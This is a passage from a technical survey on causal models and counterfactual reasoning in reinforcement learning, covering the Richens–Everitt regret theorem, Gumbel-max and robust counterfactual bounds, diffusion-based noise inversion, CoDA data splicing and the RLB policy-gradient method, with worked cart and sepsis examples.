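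- The agent has low regret after every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without looking at any other, for example by fixing it or adding 1 to it. The agent may be told which change has occurred.

If the agent's decisions are always optimal, they determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. These variables are the ancestors of the reward discussed under state abstraction. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as those in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

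The proof works by finding the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose it has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1 without seeing it, and earns 1 if it is right. We set X to 1 and want to know the resulting probability θ that Y is 1. If we also force Y to 0 with probability r, Y is 1 with probability (1 − r)θ. An optimal agent guesses 1 until this falls to one half, so if it switches at r = 0.375, then

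θ = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

We then set X to 0 and repeat the procedure. If the agent switches at r = 1/6, the probability is 0.6, so X must affect Y. The agent guesses 1 in both cases when r = 0, so only the mixtures reveal the difference. With more variables, similar comparisons recover the rest of the graph.

An imperfect agent switches slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent in this example could switch anywhere between r = 0.344 and r = 0.406, which puts θ between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak edges can be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

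The first condition excludes the usual reinforcement learning problems, including the two carts, because in them the agent earns its reward by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these problems, since they use the condition mainly to simplify the proofs, but they don't prove that it does.

The theorem also assumes that an agent must handle arbitrary interventions on every variable. Few agents face this, and one that copes with a smaller range of interventions may need to know only part of the graph. The theorem covers agents that adapt without further training, whereas an agent that can practise after each change could do well without starting with a causal model.

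"Learned a causal model" also means only that someone who could observe the agent's decisions under all these changes could work out the model from them. This doesn't show that the agent stores a graph or reasons with one. Richens and Everitt cite more direct evidence from a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the language model, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match.

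The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data can't distinguish between two causal models that call for different decisions, no learning method can ensure low regret under both. An agent that has seen roosters crow only at sunrise can't know whether the sun rises where there are no roosters, unless it goes and looks or has other relevant knowledge.

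## Computing what would have happened under another action

An agent can check a prediction about an intervention by acting and observing the result, but claims about what would have happened under a different past action are harder to check. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver, who can ask beforehand whether braking hard will avoid an accident, and afterwards whether it prevented one. The second question is counterfactual, so answering it requires keeping the noise values from that drive and changing only the braking.

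### Abduction, action, prediction

The standard method comes from Judea Pearl, and Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, apply it to single transitions. It has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from the observed state, action and next state.
2. Action: replace whatever chose the action with the alternative action.
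3. Prediction: compute the next state from the changed model and the inferred noise.

Suppose the carts are at cells 3 and 4, the agent pushes, and cart 2 ends at cell 6. Cart 2 moved two cells, so 1 + u = 2 and u = 1. Setting a to 0 then gives y' = 4 + 0 × (1 + 1) = 4, so without the push cart 2 would have stayed at cell 4. Here the result is the same whatever u is, because a cart that isn't pushed doesn't move. The value of u matters when the alternative also involves a push, as in the background section, where a short push from cells 4 and 5 implied another short push from cells 5 and 6.

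Now suppose the agent did nothing and cart 2 stayed at cell 4. Both values of u fit this observation equally well, so u is still 1 with probability 0.9. A push would therefore have sent cart 2 to cell 6 with probability 0.9 and to cell 5 with probability 0.1, the same probabilities as for a new push.

In general, if o is the observed transition, the counterfactual probability of reaching s' from state s under action a is

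P(s' | s, a, o) = Σᵤ P(u | o) · 1[f(s, a, u) = s'],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An ordinary prediction uses the same formula with P(u) in place of P(u | o).

### Whole trajectories

An episode has a separate noise term for each step. If these terms are independent and the record contains the full state, each transition gives information only about its own noise term, so abduction can proceed one step at a time. Prediction then starts from the first recorded state and applies the new actions in order. At each step it uses the noise inferred for that step, even if the new actions have moved the carts to different positions.

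Take an episode in which the agent pushes three times:

| Step | Carts before | Carts after | Inferred noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 6 | u = 1 |
| 2 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 6 | unknown |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 | u = 0 |

If the agent had waited during the first step and then pushed twice, cart 2 would have finished at cell 6. The carts would still have been at cells 3 and 4 when step 2 began. The noise for that step is unknown, so the push sends cart 2 to cell 6 with probability 0.9 and to cell 5 with probability 0.1. If cart 2 goes to cell 6, the last push only closes the gap between the carts. If it goes to cell 5, the last push hits it and, since u = 0 at step 3, moves it one cell to cell 6.

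A new simulation with the same actions would put cart 2 at cell 7 with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Given the record, the probability is 0, because the record shows that any push at step 3 would have been short.

Repeating the calculation for every state and action at every step gives a counterfactual MDP, whose transition probabilities change from step to step. A planner can search this MDP for better actions than the recorded ones. Later sections describe how to use this search to train agents and explain outcomes.

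Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove that a new policy's counterfactual returns, averaged over the recorded episodes, equal its expected return in new episodes. Computing counterfactuals therefore leaves the average unchanged, but shows in which individual episodes the new policy would have done better or worse.

Errors in the transition model also carry over into the calculation. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Oberst and Sontag left the patients' glucose levels out of the transition model. For one patient who died, all five sampled counterfactuals ended in discharge after treatment stopped, even though the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

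### What experiments cannot settle

As the rival cart model in the background section showed, even a perfect transition model doesn't determine the counterfactuals. For a simpler example, let U be a fair coin and let the action a be 0 or 1. Compare two models of an outcome Y:

Y = U

Y = U ⊕ a.

In both models, Y is 1 half the time under either action. An agent that chooses its actions freely can't tell the models apart, however many times it tries each action, because every trial uses a new U and shows the outcome of only one action. Yet the models give opposite counterfactuals. If the agent chose a = 0 and saw Y = 1, then U was 1 in both models. Had it chosen a = 1 instead, Y would have been 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

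Intermediate answers are also possible. If a hidden variable selects the second rule with probability q and the first rule otherwise, the probability that Y would still have been 1 is 1 − q. The experimental results are the same for any q from 0 to 1. This problem is separate from the hidden causes discussed earlier, which bias a log of someone else's actions but don't bias it if the agent sets the actions itself.

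The arbitrary order of next states in Luczkow's construction creates the same ambiguity. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. If outcome 2 occurs and the outcomes are listed in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the uniform random number that picked it was between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that gives outcome 3 under the alternative. Swapping outcomes 3 and 4 in the list fits the data equally well, but the same range then gives outcome 4.

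We can compute what would have happened in a simulator under another action by running the same step twice with the same random numbers and different actions. Reusing the random seed may not be enough to keep those numbers the same. If the program draws a random number only when two carts collide, and the collision happens in only one run, the two runs will use different random numbers for every later draw.

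### Noise that works in one direction

Without such a simulator, the analyst has to assume something about how noise affects the next state. Lu and colleagues prove that the data determine the counterfactual outcome if the noise is independent of the state and action, and the next state is a smooth, strictly monotonic function of the noise for each state and action. For a given state and action, each possible next state then corresponds to exactly one value of the noise.

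If a higher noise value always means a higher outcome, the counterfactual outcome has the same percentile under the new action as the observed outcome had under the original one. Suppose a gentle push moves a cart 2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a hard push moves it 5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Both distances are normally distributed. If a gentle push moved the cart 2.5 metres, one standard deviation above average, a hard push would have moved it 6 metres, also one standard deviation above average.

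The direction of monotonicity has to be the same for every action, which the theorem as stated doesn't require. With standard normal noise U, the next state could be U under one action and −U under the other. Both functions are strictly monotonic, but if the next state was x under one action, this model predicts −x under the other, whereas a model in which the next state is always U predicts x. Lu and colleagues suggest networks with only positive weights, which enforce a single direction.

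The theorem doesn't apply to the two carts. If the agent does nothing, y' is the same for both values of u, so the function isn't strictly monotonic in u. With a finite set of next states and continuous noise, strict monotonicity always fails, because many noise values must lead to the same state.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

For finite sets of outcomes, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pₖ be the probability of outcome k under the action taken and p'ₖ its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome cannot be a different outcome j whenever

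p'ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p'ⱼ / pⱼ.

The outcome can therefore change only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor.

For example, suppose three outcomes have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the action taken and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) under the alternative, and outcome 3 occurred. Dividing each outcome's probability under the alternative by its probability under the action taken gives ratios of 0.5, 1 and 4. Because outcome 3 has the highest ratio, stability implies with certainty that the alternative would also have led to outcome 3.

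In the fair coin example, both ratios are 1, so stability selects the model Y = U. That seems sensible if the action doesn't affect the coin. But if the action chooses which of two separate coins to toss, the probabilities are the same, and stability still implies that the other coin would have landed the same way up, even though its result is independent. Stability is therefore a claim about the mechanism, and experience with the environment may support or weaken it even though transition data can't.

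Stability also leaves some cases open. If outcome 1 had occurred instead, it would fix the probability of outcome 1 under the alternative at 0.5 but allow outcome 2 any probability from 0 to 0.5. To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag use a particular model that satisfies stability, the Gumbel-max SCM. It draws a separate noise term gₖ for each outcome and selects

the k with the largest ln pₖ + gₖ.

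Each gₖ is −ln(−ln w), where w is uniform between 0 and 1. This is a standard Gumbel variable, and it makes each outcome k occur with probability pₖ.

For example, let the noise terms be 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. Under the action taken, the sums are −0.31, −0.70 and 0.70, so outcome 3 occurs. Under the alternative action, they are −1.00, −0.70 and 2.08, so outcome 3 occurs again. Because the noise stays fixed, another outcome can overtake the observed one only if its log probability rises by more than the observed outcome's, which is why the model satisfies stability.

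Abduction must recover unobserved noise terms. The simplest way is to draw many sets of them and keep those that reproduce the observed outcome. For an outcome with probability 0.1, this keeps about one set in ten. Oberst and Sontag describe a faster method, which samples the largest sum first and then draws the others from distributions cut off at that value. Applying the alternative action's probabilities to the noise from either method gives samples of the counterfactual outcome.

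The Gumbel-max model works with any transition model that has finitely many states, which helps explain its popularity. But the data don't support it over any other model with the same transition probabilities.

### Bounds over every compatible model

One can calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible model allows, instead of choosing a single model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates these bounds for MDPs with known transition probabilities.

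Let p be the probability of the transition that occurred, and q the probability of the outcome we are asking about under the alternative. Picture the noise as a line of length 1. The observed transition occupies a stretch of total length p, and the other outcome occupies a stretch of total length q. The transition probabilities fix these lengths but not how far the stretches overlap. The overlap must be at least p + q − 1, if that is positive, and at most the smaller of p and q. Dividing by p gives the bounds

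max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p).

In the example with three outcomes, outcome 3 had probability 0.1 under the action taken and 0.4 under the alternative. Without assumptions, the probability that outcome 3 would have happened again under the alternative could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The previous answer was certain only because of the stability assumption.

The bounds are narrower when the observed outcome was likely. A long push has probability 0.9 wherever the carts touch. After a long push from cells 4 and 5, the probability that a push from cells 5 and 6 would also have been long is between 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 1. After a short push from cells 4 and 5, the probability that the push from cells 5 and 6 would also have been short can be anything from 0 to 1. Analysts often ask about a record because something unlikely happened, and the bounds tend to be least informative for those records.

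Lally and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual than in an ordinary prediction, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. They introduce it because the Gumbel-max model can violate it. In their example, the next state could have been 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and state 1 occurred. From a different starting state, state 0 has probability 0.4 and state 2 has probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, making state 2 more likely even though it was possible and didn't occur. Monotonicity prevents either probability from rising, and since the two must add up to 1, they have to stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

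The table returns to the example with three outcomes, this time supposing that outcome 1 occurred. It compares the probabilities under the alternative.

| Outcome | Ordinary prediction | No assumptions | Stability and monotonicity | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.38 |

The fourth column gives a range for outcome 1 rather than exactly 0.5 because Lally and colleagues require stability only for the outcome that occurred, while Oberst and Sontag require it for every outcome that could have occurred.

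Formulas like these matter because a direct search is infeasible. In the general method that Lally and colleagues start from, each value of the noise specifies the next state for every combination of state and action, so a grid with 16 cells and 4 actions has 16⁶⁴ (about 10⁷⁷) possible noise values. They prove that the search reduces to short formulas for each transition. Computing all the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

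In their tests, the bounds without assumptions had an average width of 0.10 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.65 in a much more random version. Assuming stability and monotonicity reduced these widths only to 0.08 and 0.55, though the two assumptions can settle particular cases, as they did after outcome 3.

A planner can still use the bounds by choosing the actions with the best worst case. In the sepsis simulation, the worst-case return averaged 1,660 for this method and −85 for policies planned with the Gumbel-max model. This comparison favours the method because it maximises the worst case. When Lally and colleagues sampled compatible models at random, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average for one patient who had died, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

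Both approaches correctly estimated the average return of a new policy. Oberst and Sontag's averaging result holds for every model with the right transition probabilities, so these correct estimates aren't evidence for the Gumbel-max model.

In practice, the transition probabilities are also estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and extends the bounds to cover every value in that interval. If we knew only that a long push has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the lower bound of 0.89 calculated above would fall to 0.70/0.85 = 0.82.

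The method was tested on a policy with a true expected return of 333 in the predictable grid world. The table shows the bounds on the policy's counterfactual return, averaged over 100 recorded paths.

| Paths used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

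With a million paths, nearly all the remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model. More data of the same kind can't reduce the width below 138.

### When the recorded path stops mattering

As a counterfactual path moves away from the recorded one, the record may become less informative about it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the record's influence can disappear in the Gumbel-max model. If the recorded state and action have no possible next state in common with the counterfactual state and action, the counterfactual transition probabilities equal the ordinary ones.

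The model has a separate noise term for each next state, so observing which state occurred gives information only about the noise terms of states that were possible under the action taken. If the other action can lead only to different states, their noise terms are as uncertain as before.

This happens at step 3 of the three-push episode above. The recorded push from cells 5 and 6 could have led to (6, 7) or (6, 8). In the counterfactual where the last push makes contact, the carts are at 4 and 5, and a push leads to (5, 6) or (5, 7). The two cases share no next state, so the recorded short push has no effect on the Gumbel-max model's prediction. The model puts cart 2 at cell 7 with probability 0.09, as a new simulation would. The original cart model gives this outcome a probability of 0.

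The loss of influence comes from the Gumbel-max model, not from counterfactuals in general. Across all compatible models, the probability of cell 7 ranges from 0 to 0.1, so some models with the same transition probabilities make full use of the record. The choice of variables also matters. If we apply the Gumbel-max model to the distance cart 2 moves instead of the next state, a push in contact moves it one cell or two, with the same probabilities wherever the carts are. By stability, a short push in the record then implies a short push in the counterfactual. Describing the change in the state, or splitting the state into components, can therefore preserve information that a single label for the whole state discards.

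Kazemi and colleagues keep the undivided state and restrict the search to paths that the recorded path still influences. The recorded path has one-step influence on a counterfactual state and action if their sets of possible next states overlap, and k-step influence if such an overlap can occur within the next k steps. The algorithm removes actions that might lead to states without this influence, then searches for the best policy that uses only the remaining actions. A larger k allows the counterfactual path to move further from the recorded one.

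They tried this on a four-by-four grid where the recorded agent fell into a dangerous state at step 3. With k up to 6, no permitted policy did better than the record. With k at 7 or more, the agent could reach the goal and earn the best possible return. Part of this improvement may come from the definition, which counts the record as influential by default when fewer than k steps remain.

The restriction can also exclude good advice. In Kazemi and colleagues' epidemic model, the recorded policy did nothing while an infection spread from one person in a population of ten. Vaccinating that person at the first step removes them from the population and ends the epidemic, but the search found this plan only when the restriction was lifted completely. Predicting that the plan works requires no information from the recorded episode, so an answer that the record influences only weakly can still be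 correct, though it is less specific to that episode.

### Recovering the noise behind an image

Listing every outcome with its probability is impractical when the state is an image. Lu and colleagues instead train a network to generate the next state from the current state, the action and some noise. They also train an encoder to estimate the noise from an observed next state. More recent work uses diffusion models, which can recover the noise without a separate encoder.

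A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, using a network trained to predict the noise added to images. In a deterministic version called DDIM, only the starting noise is random. The same starting noise z, state and action therefore always produce the same next image, so the model can serve as the function s' = f(s, a, z) in an SCM.

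*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) uses this property for abduction. The program runs the deterministic process backwards from the observed image to its starting noise, then forwards again under the intervention. For a video game, this could mean taking a frame in which the character stood still, recovering z, and generating the frame in which the character jumped.

The backward run also needs the original state and action as inputs. Without them, z encodes everything in the image, including the action's effects, so traces of standing still can carry over into the frame with the jump. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) therefore conditions both directions on the image's causes. With a perfect noise predictor, running backwards and then forwards with the same causes returns the original image exactly.

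In practice, inversion is approximate. Each backward step should use the network's prediction for the noisier image it is about to reach, but that image isn't available yet, so the program uses the prediction for the current one. Suppose a forward step turns z into s = z − 0.1z². Starting from z = 2 gives s = 1.6. The approximate inverse, s + 0.1s², returns 1.86 instead of 2, and applying the forward step to 1.86 gives 1.51 instead of 1.6. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) identifies this kind of error as a flaw in standard methods, because a mistake in the inferred noise carries through to the counterfactual.

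Replaying the original action with the inferred noise is a useful check on the inversion, but it can't show that the counterfactual is right, since both coin models above pass it.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) proves that inversion can give exact counterfactuals even if the model's ordinary predictions are wrong. Suppose the next state is the action plus noise z with a standard deviation of 2, but the model has learned a standard deviation of 1, so its predictions are too narrow. If action 1 led to state 4, inversion still correctly gives z = 3, so action 2 would have led to state 5. The wrong distribution doesn't matter because the program never samples from it. The proof guarantees the counterfactuals of some SCM that fits the MDP, but that SCM may not be the environment's own.

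They also bound the effect of other errors. Let ε be the largest error in the learned function and ε_inv the error in reproducing the observed state after inversion. Let Λ limit how much more a change in the noise can matter under the alternative than it did in the observed transition. The counterfactual is then wrong by at most

(1 + Λ)ε + Λε_inv.

With Λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and ε_inv = 0.05, the limit is 0.25.

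Kim and colleagues tested the method on Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under randomly generated obstacles. They trained a diffusion model on ordinary game recordings and compared its usual predictions with those it made after inversion. With inversion, the average pixel error in the obstacles fell from 9.57 to 2.34, and the images still showed the effect of the new action. The game suits the method because its obstacles appear in the image whatever the dinosaur does.

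In the cart example, no inversion can recover u when the agent does nothing, because the picture is the same whether a push would have been long or short. Λ in the error bound would have to be infinite. A deterministic inversion still returns one starting noise, so the model predicts one result for the counterfactual push, whereas the correct answer is cell 6 with probability 0.9 and cell 5 with probability 0.1.

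## Training agents on counterfactual experience

A recorded step shows the result of only one action. An agent that can work out what other actions would have done can learn from them without acting again. This requires some knowledge of the environment, and methods differ mainly in how much they need. Some start with a complete causal model, some learn one from data, and one needs only information about which parts of the state were not interacting.

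### Replaying recorded episodes

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, proposed Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search for agents that see only part of the state. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the implementation takes the true rules for transitions, observations and rewards as given, and only the initial state is uncertain. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind a recorded episode.
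2. Simulate what other policies would have done with the same noise.
3. Train the policy to reproduce the simulated actions, giving more weight to those with higher returns.

With a perfect model, replaying recorded episodes would give the same expected return as simulating new ones, by Oberst and Sontag's averaging result from the previous section. Replay has an advantage when the model has the right rules but the wrong distribution of noise. Kim and colleagues describe this as the method's motivation, since the mechanisms of an environment can be easier to model than the situations that arise in it.

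Suppose a simulator of the two carts has the right rules but makes long and short pushes equally likely, when 90% of pushes are actually long. In new simulations, a push on contact moves cart 2 by 1.5 cells on average. If we instead infer u from each recorded push and replay it, the average is 1.9, which is correct. But a record in which the agent did nothing contains no information about u, so the replay has to draw u from the simulator's wrong distribution. If half the records are like this, the average is 1.7.

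A recorded episode is more useful when some of the state is hidden, because a single hidden fact can affect every later step. Suppose cart 1 starts at cell 0 and the agent can't see cart 2, but can feel a bump. If the first bump comes as cart 1 leaves cell 2, cart 2 must have started at cell 3, and the program can replay the whole episode from there under any other policy. If the agent stopped after one push without a bump, the record rules out only cell 1. During training, the policy must still choose actions using only what the agent would have observed. If it were given cart 2's inferred position, it would learn to rely on information it won't have when it acts in the environment.

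### Learning the causal model first

Outside a simulator, it is a strong assumption that the environment's rules are known. Lu and colleagues instead learn a causal model and use it to add generated transitions to a fixed set of recorded ones. They train the generator and noise encoder from the previous section together, against a third network trained to distinguish real transitions from generated ones. For each recorded transition, the program infers the noise, picks an alternative action at random and generates the next state. The agent then learns from the real and generated transitions by Q-learning, which estimates the expected return of each action in each state.

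They prove that Q-learning on the enlarged data converges to the optimal values if the transition dynamics are given, there are finitely many states and actions, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Their theorem about identifying counterfactuals doesn't apply to finitely many states with continuous noise (see the previous section), so the two guarantees rarely both hold. But Q-learning doesn't need the counterfactuals to be identified. It needs only the right transition probabilities, which every compatible causal model provides.

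Lu and colleagues tested their method mainly on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, with added noise and eleven actions instead of two. The training data consisted of 50 to 250 trials of 20 random actions each. Their method earned more reward than seven alternatives at every dataset size, with the largest advantage on the smallest datasets. The alternatives included models that predict a single next state, a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions.

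A second version of the method learns a hidden characteristic of each individual from a few consecutive steps, groups similar individuals and trains a policy for each group. On CartPole with the gravity of five planets and dwarf planets, these policies outperformed general ones. None of the competing methods could tailor its policy to the gravity, so the result is stronger evidence for tailoring policies than for using counterfactuals.

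Lu and colleagues also applied both versions to hospital records of 15,656 sepsis patients. The learned policies had higher estimated values than the physicians' decisions, but those estimates came from the same kind of learning that produced the policies. The researchers acknowledge they can't verify the real effect of the treatments. Their model assumes that the noise is independent of the action. If doctors gave more of a drug to patients who looked worse in ways the records don't capture, the inferred noise and the generated outcomes would both be wrong.

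### Splicing transitions together

When parts of the environment don't interact, an agent can create new transitions without inferring noise or predicting anything. Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA), the method of Pitis and colleagues whose local causal models and learned masks appeared earlier, combines parts of two real transitions:

1. Find the local causal graph of each transition and divide it into components that have no edges between them.
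2. Choose a component, or a group of them, that is separate from the rest in both transitions.
3. Copy its state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
4. Compute the local graph for the new state and action, and keep the result only if the copied part is still separate.

When the carts are apart, cart 1 and the action form one component, and cart 2 forms another. Suppose that in one transition the carts are at cells 2 and 7, and a push moves cart 1 to cell 3. In another, the carts are at cells 4 and 9, and the agent does nothing. Copying cart 2 from the second transition into the first gives a new transition in which the carts start at cells 2 and 9, and a push moves cart 1 to cell 3 while cart 2 stays at cell 9. The agent never experienced this transition, but it is exactly what would have happened if the agent had pushed cart 1 from that starting state.

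The last step matters because combining two transitions in which the carts are apart can produce one in which they collide. If cart 2 comes instead from a transition in which the carts stood at 0 and 3, the new state has carts at 2 and 3. The copied outcomes would put both carts in cell 3 after a push. The graph for this state shows contact, so the program discards the transition.

Given n samples from a region whose graph has m components, there are n choices for each component and so

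nᵐ possible combinations.

With two components, 1,000 transitions give a million combinations, some of which fail the check. If we draw two starting pairs at random from the 36 in which the carts are apart, and take cart 1 from one and cart 2 from the other, the carts are still apart and in the right order 84% of the time. The million combinations contain only 1,000 observations of each cart, so the agent sees more situations but gets no new information about how either cart moves by itself.

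Pitis and colleagues point out that some familiar techniques are special cases of CoDA. Hindsight relabelling can swap the goal of an attempt because the goal never affects how objects move. Changing the textures or lighting in training images relies on a similar independence. These independences hold everywhere, but CoDA also uses some that hold only locally.

### How much splicing helps

In a version of Pong with continuous movement, Pitis and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets, without further play. The state has three parts, the ball and the two paddles. The program learned the masks and the reward function from the same data. The table gives the average success over ten runs. In the "model" columns, the training data also includes predictions from an ensemble of seven learned models, a method called MBPO.

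| Real transitions | Real only | Real + model, 1:1 | Real + CoDA, 1:1 | Real + CoDA, 1:3 | Real + CoDA + model, 1:3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 73.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 78.3 |

Agents trained on 25,000 real transitions and as many spliced ones did about as well as agents trained on 75,000 real transitions alone (43.2). With 50,000 of each, they slightly outperformed agents trained on 100,000 real ones. The advantage shrinks as real data becomes plentiful. Adding the model's predictions to CoDA helped on the two smallest datasets but hurt on the largest, probably because errors in the predictions matter more once the agent has enough real data.

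In two tasks where a robot pushes an object or slides two pucks, CoDA roughly doubled the speed of learning over a baseline that already used hindsight relabelling. But the CoDA agents used the hand-written 10 cm rule instead of a learned graph, so the result is stronger evidence for splicing than for learning where to splice.

### Selection bias and wrong graphs

CoDA can recombine only parts that weren't interacting, so it makes interactions rarer in the training data. If the carts are in contact in 20% of real transitions, adding an equal number of spliced ones reduces that share to 10%. In a task with four bouncing objects, Pitis and colleagues enlarged the data about eightfold, which would reduce a 20% share to about 2.5%.

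The spliced transitions still have the right probabilities for their states and actions, so an agent that kept a separate table entry for each state would not learn anything false. But a neural network shares parameters between states, so it may fit the common transitions at the expense of the rare ones. Pitis and colleagues found their agents fairly robust to this. In Pong, agents trained with five spliced transitions for each real one did slightly worse than those trained with three. They attribute this to the shift in the data, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

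Choosing splices by their outcomes would be worse. If a program were more likely to select transitions in which a push sent cart 2 a long way, the agent would overestimate how often pushes send it that far. Pitis and colleagues warn that some ways of prioritising data, including a common form of hindsight relabelling, can have this effect.

A missing edge in the graph is worse than a false one, because it can create impossible transitions, while a false edge only makes the program skip valid splices. Suppose a push with the carts at cells 4 and 5 sends cart 2 to cell 7, and the mask leaves out the collision. The program could then copy cart 2's jump into a transition where cart 1 was at cell 0 and the agent did nothing. The agent would learn that cart 2 sometimes moves by itself, and it might wait for that instead of pushing. A learned mask is most likely to be wrong about collisions, because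 they are rare.

Some invalid splices pass the check even when the local graph is right. The check compares graphs, so it won't reject a splice between the dry room and the icy room from the earlier example unless the mask includes an edge from the floor. Noise that affects several components at once causes a similar problem. For example, a splice can combine a cart hit by the earlier gust of wind with one that wasn't. Pitis and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent, which excludes such gusts.

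### Separating an action's effect from luck

Counterfactuals can also serve as a standard of comparison for what the agent did. Policy gradient methods, such as the REINFORCE method mentioned earlier, adjust the probability of each action according to the return that followed it. To reduce the influence of luck, they usually subtract a baseline b from the return G:

average of (G − b)z, where z = ∇ log π(a | s).

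The vector z is the direction in which the policy's parameters must change to make the action more likely. Its average over actions sampled from the policy is zero, so subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action being evaluated.

Suppose a tailwind adds 10 to the return and a headwind subtracts 10, each occurring half the time, and a good action adds 1 more than a bad one. If we try the two actions in separate episodes, the difference in return is 21, 1 or −19, depending on the winds. The average is 1, but the variance is 200, so we need 800 comparisons to reduce the standard error to 0.5. If both actions face the same wind, the difference is always 1.

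REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, makes the second kind of comparison:

1. Run the current policy and record an episode.
2. From a state in the episode, draw m − 1 alternative sequences of actions from the same policy.
3. Predict what would have followed each of them, using the noise from the recorded steps.
4. Compare the return of each of the m trajectories with the average return of the other m − 1, and update the policy using all m comparisons.

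In the wind example with m = 4, two good actions each return 11 in a tailwind and two bad ones each return 10. Each good action beats the average of the other three by 0.67, and each bad action falls short by 0.67. In a headwind the returns are −9 and −10, so the differences are the same. RLOO, an existing method, uses the same formula but gives each trajectory its own noise, so a good action in a headwind can look far worse than a bad one in a tailwind.

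### When the comparison is fair

Kim and colleagues prove that RLB is unbiased, meaning its updates are right on average, under three conditions. The noise terms must be independent of one another and of the policy's parameters, the counterfactuals must be exact for some causal model that fits the environment, and each alternative trajectory must draw its actions afresh. Each alternative trajectory, taken alone, is then an ordinary sample of what the policy would do. The baseline for an action depends on the wind and on the other trajectories' choices, and neither contains information about the action being judged.

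With a learned model, the bias is at most the model's average error in the expected return multiplied by the largest possible length of z. Such errors can arise when the recovered noise contains information about the recorded action. Kim and colleagues recovered noise from video game images, and a small network given that noise identified which of three actions the agent had taken with 98% accuracy. The generated images didn't seem to contain this information. Another network guessed the recorded action from them 53% of the time, no better than the 55% it achieved from the preceding frame and the new action alone.

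Sharing noise lowers variance only if a further condition holds, and can otherwise raise it. Suppose action 1 is better in a tailwind and action 2 is better in a headwind. All the trajectories in a group share the same wind, so they all favor the same action. Using a separate wind for each trajectory would partly average out this effect within the group, but with shared wind, averaging it out requires more recorded episodes.

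Kim and colleagues measure the two effects separately. Let V(u) be the average return over the policy's actions when the noise is u. Then σ_luck is the standard deviation of V(u), and σ_inter is the largest standard deviation, over the possible choices of actions, of G − V(u). RLB is guaranteed a variance no higher than RLOO's if

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter.

For m = 4, the condition requires luck to be at least 3.83 times as large as the interaction. This is sufficient but not necessary, and in a small test problem with one source of pure luck and one source of interaction, the exact threshold was 1.58. RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO without luck and 0.35 times the variance with luck at three times the interaction. The effect on learning was smaller. After 2,000 updates, RLB chose the better action with probability 0.835 at both levels of luck, while RLOO did so with probability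 0.855 without luck and 0.790 with the higher level.

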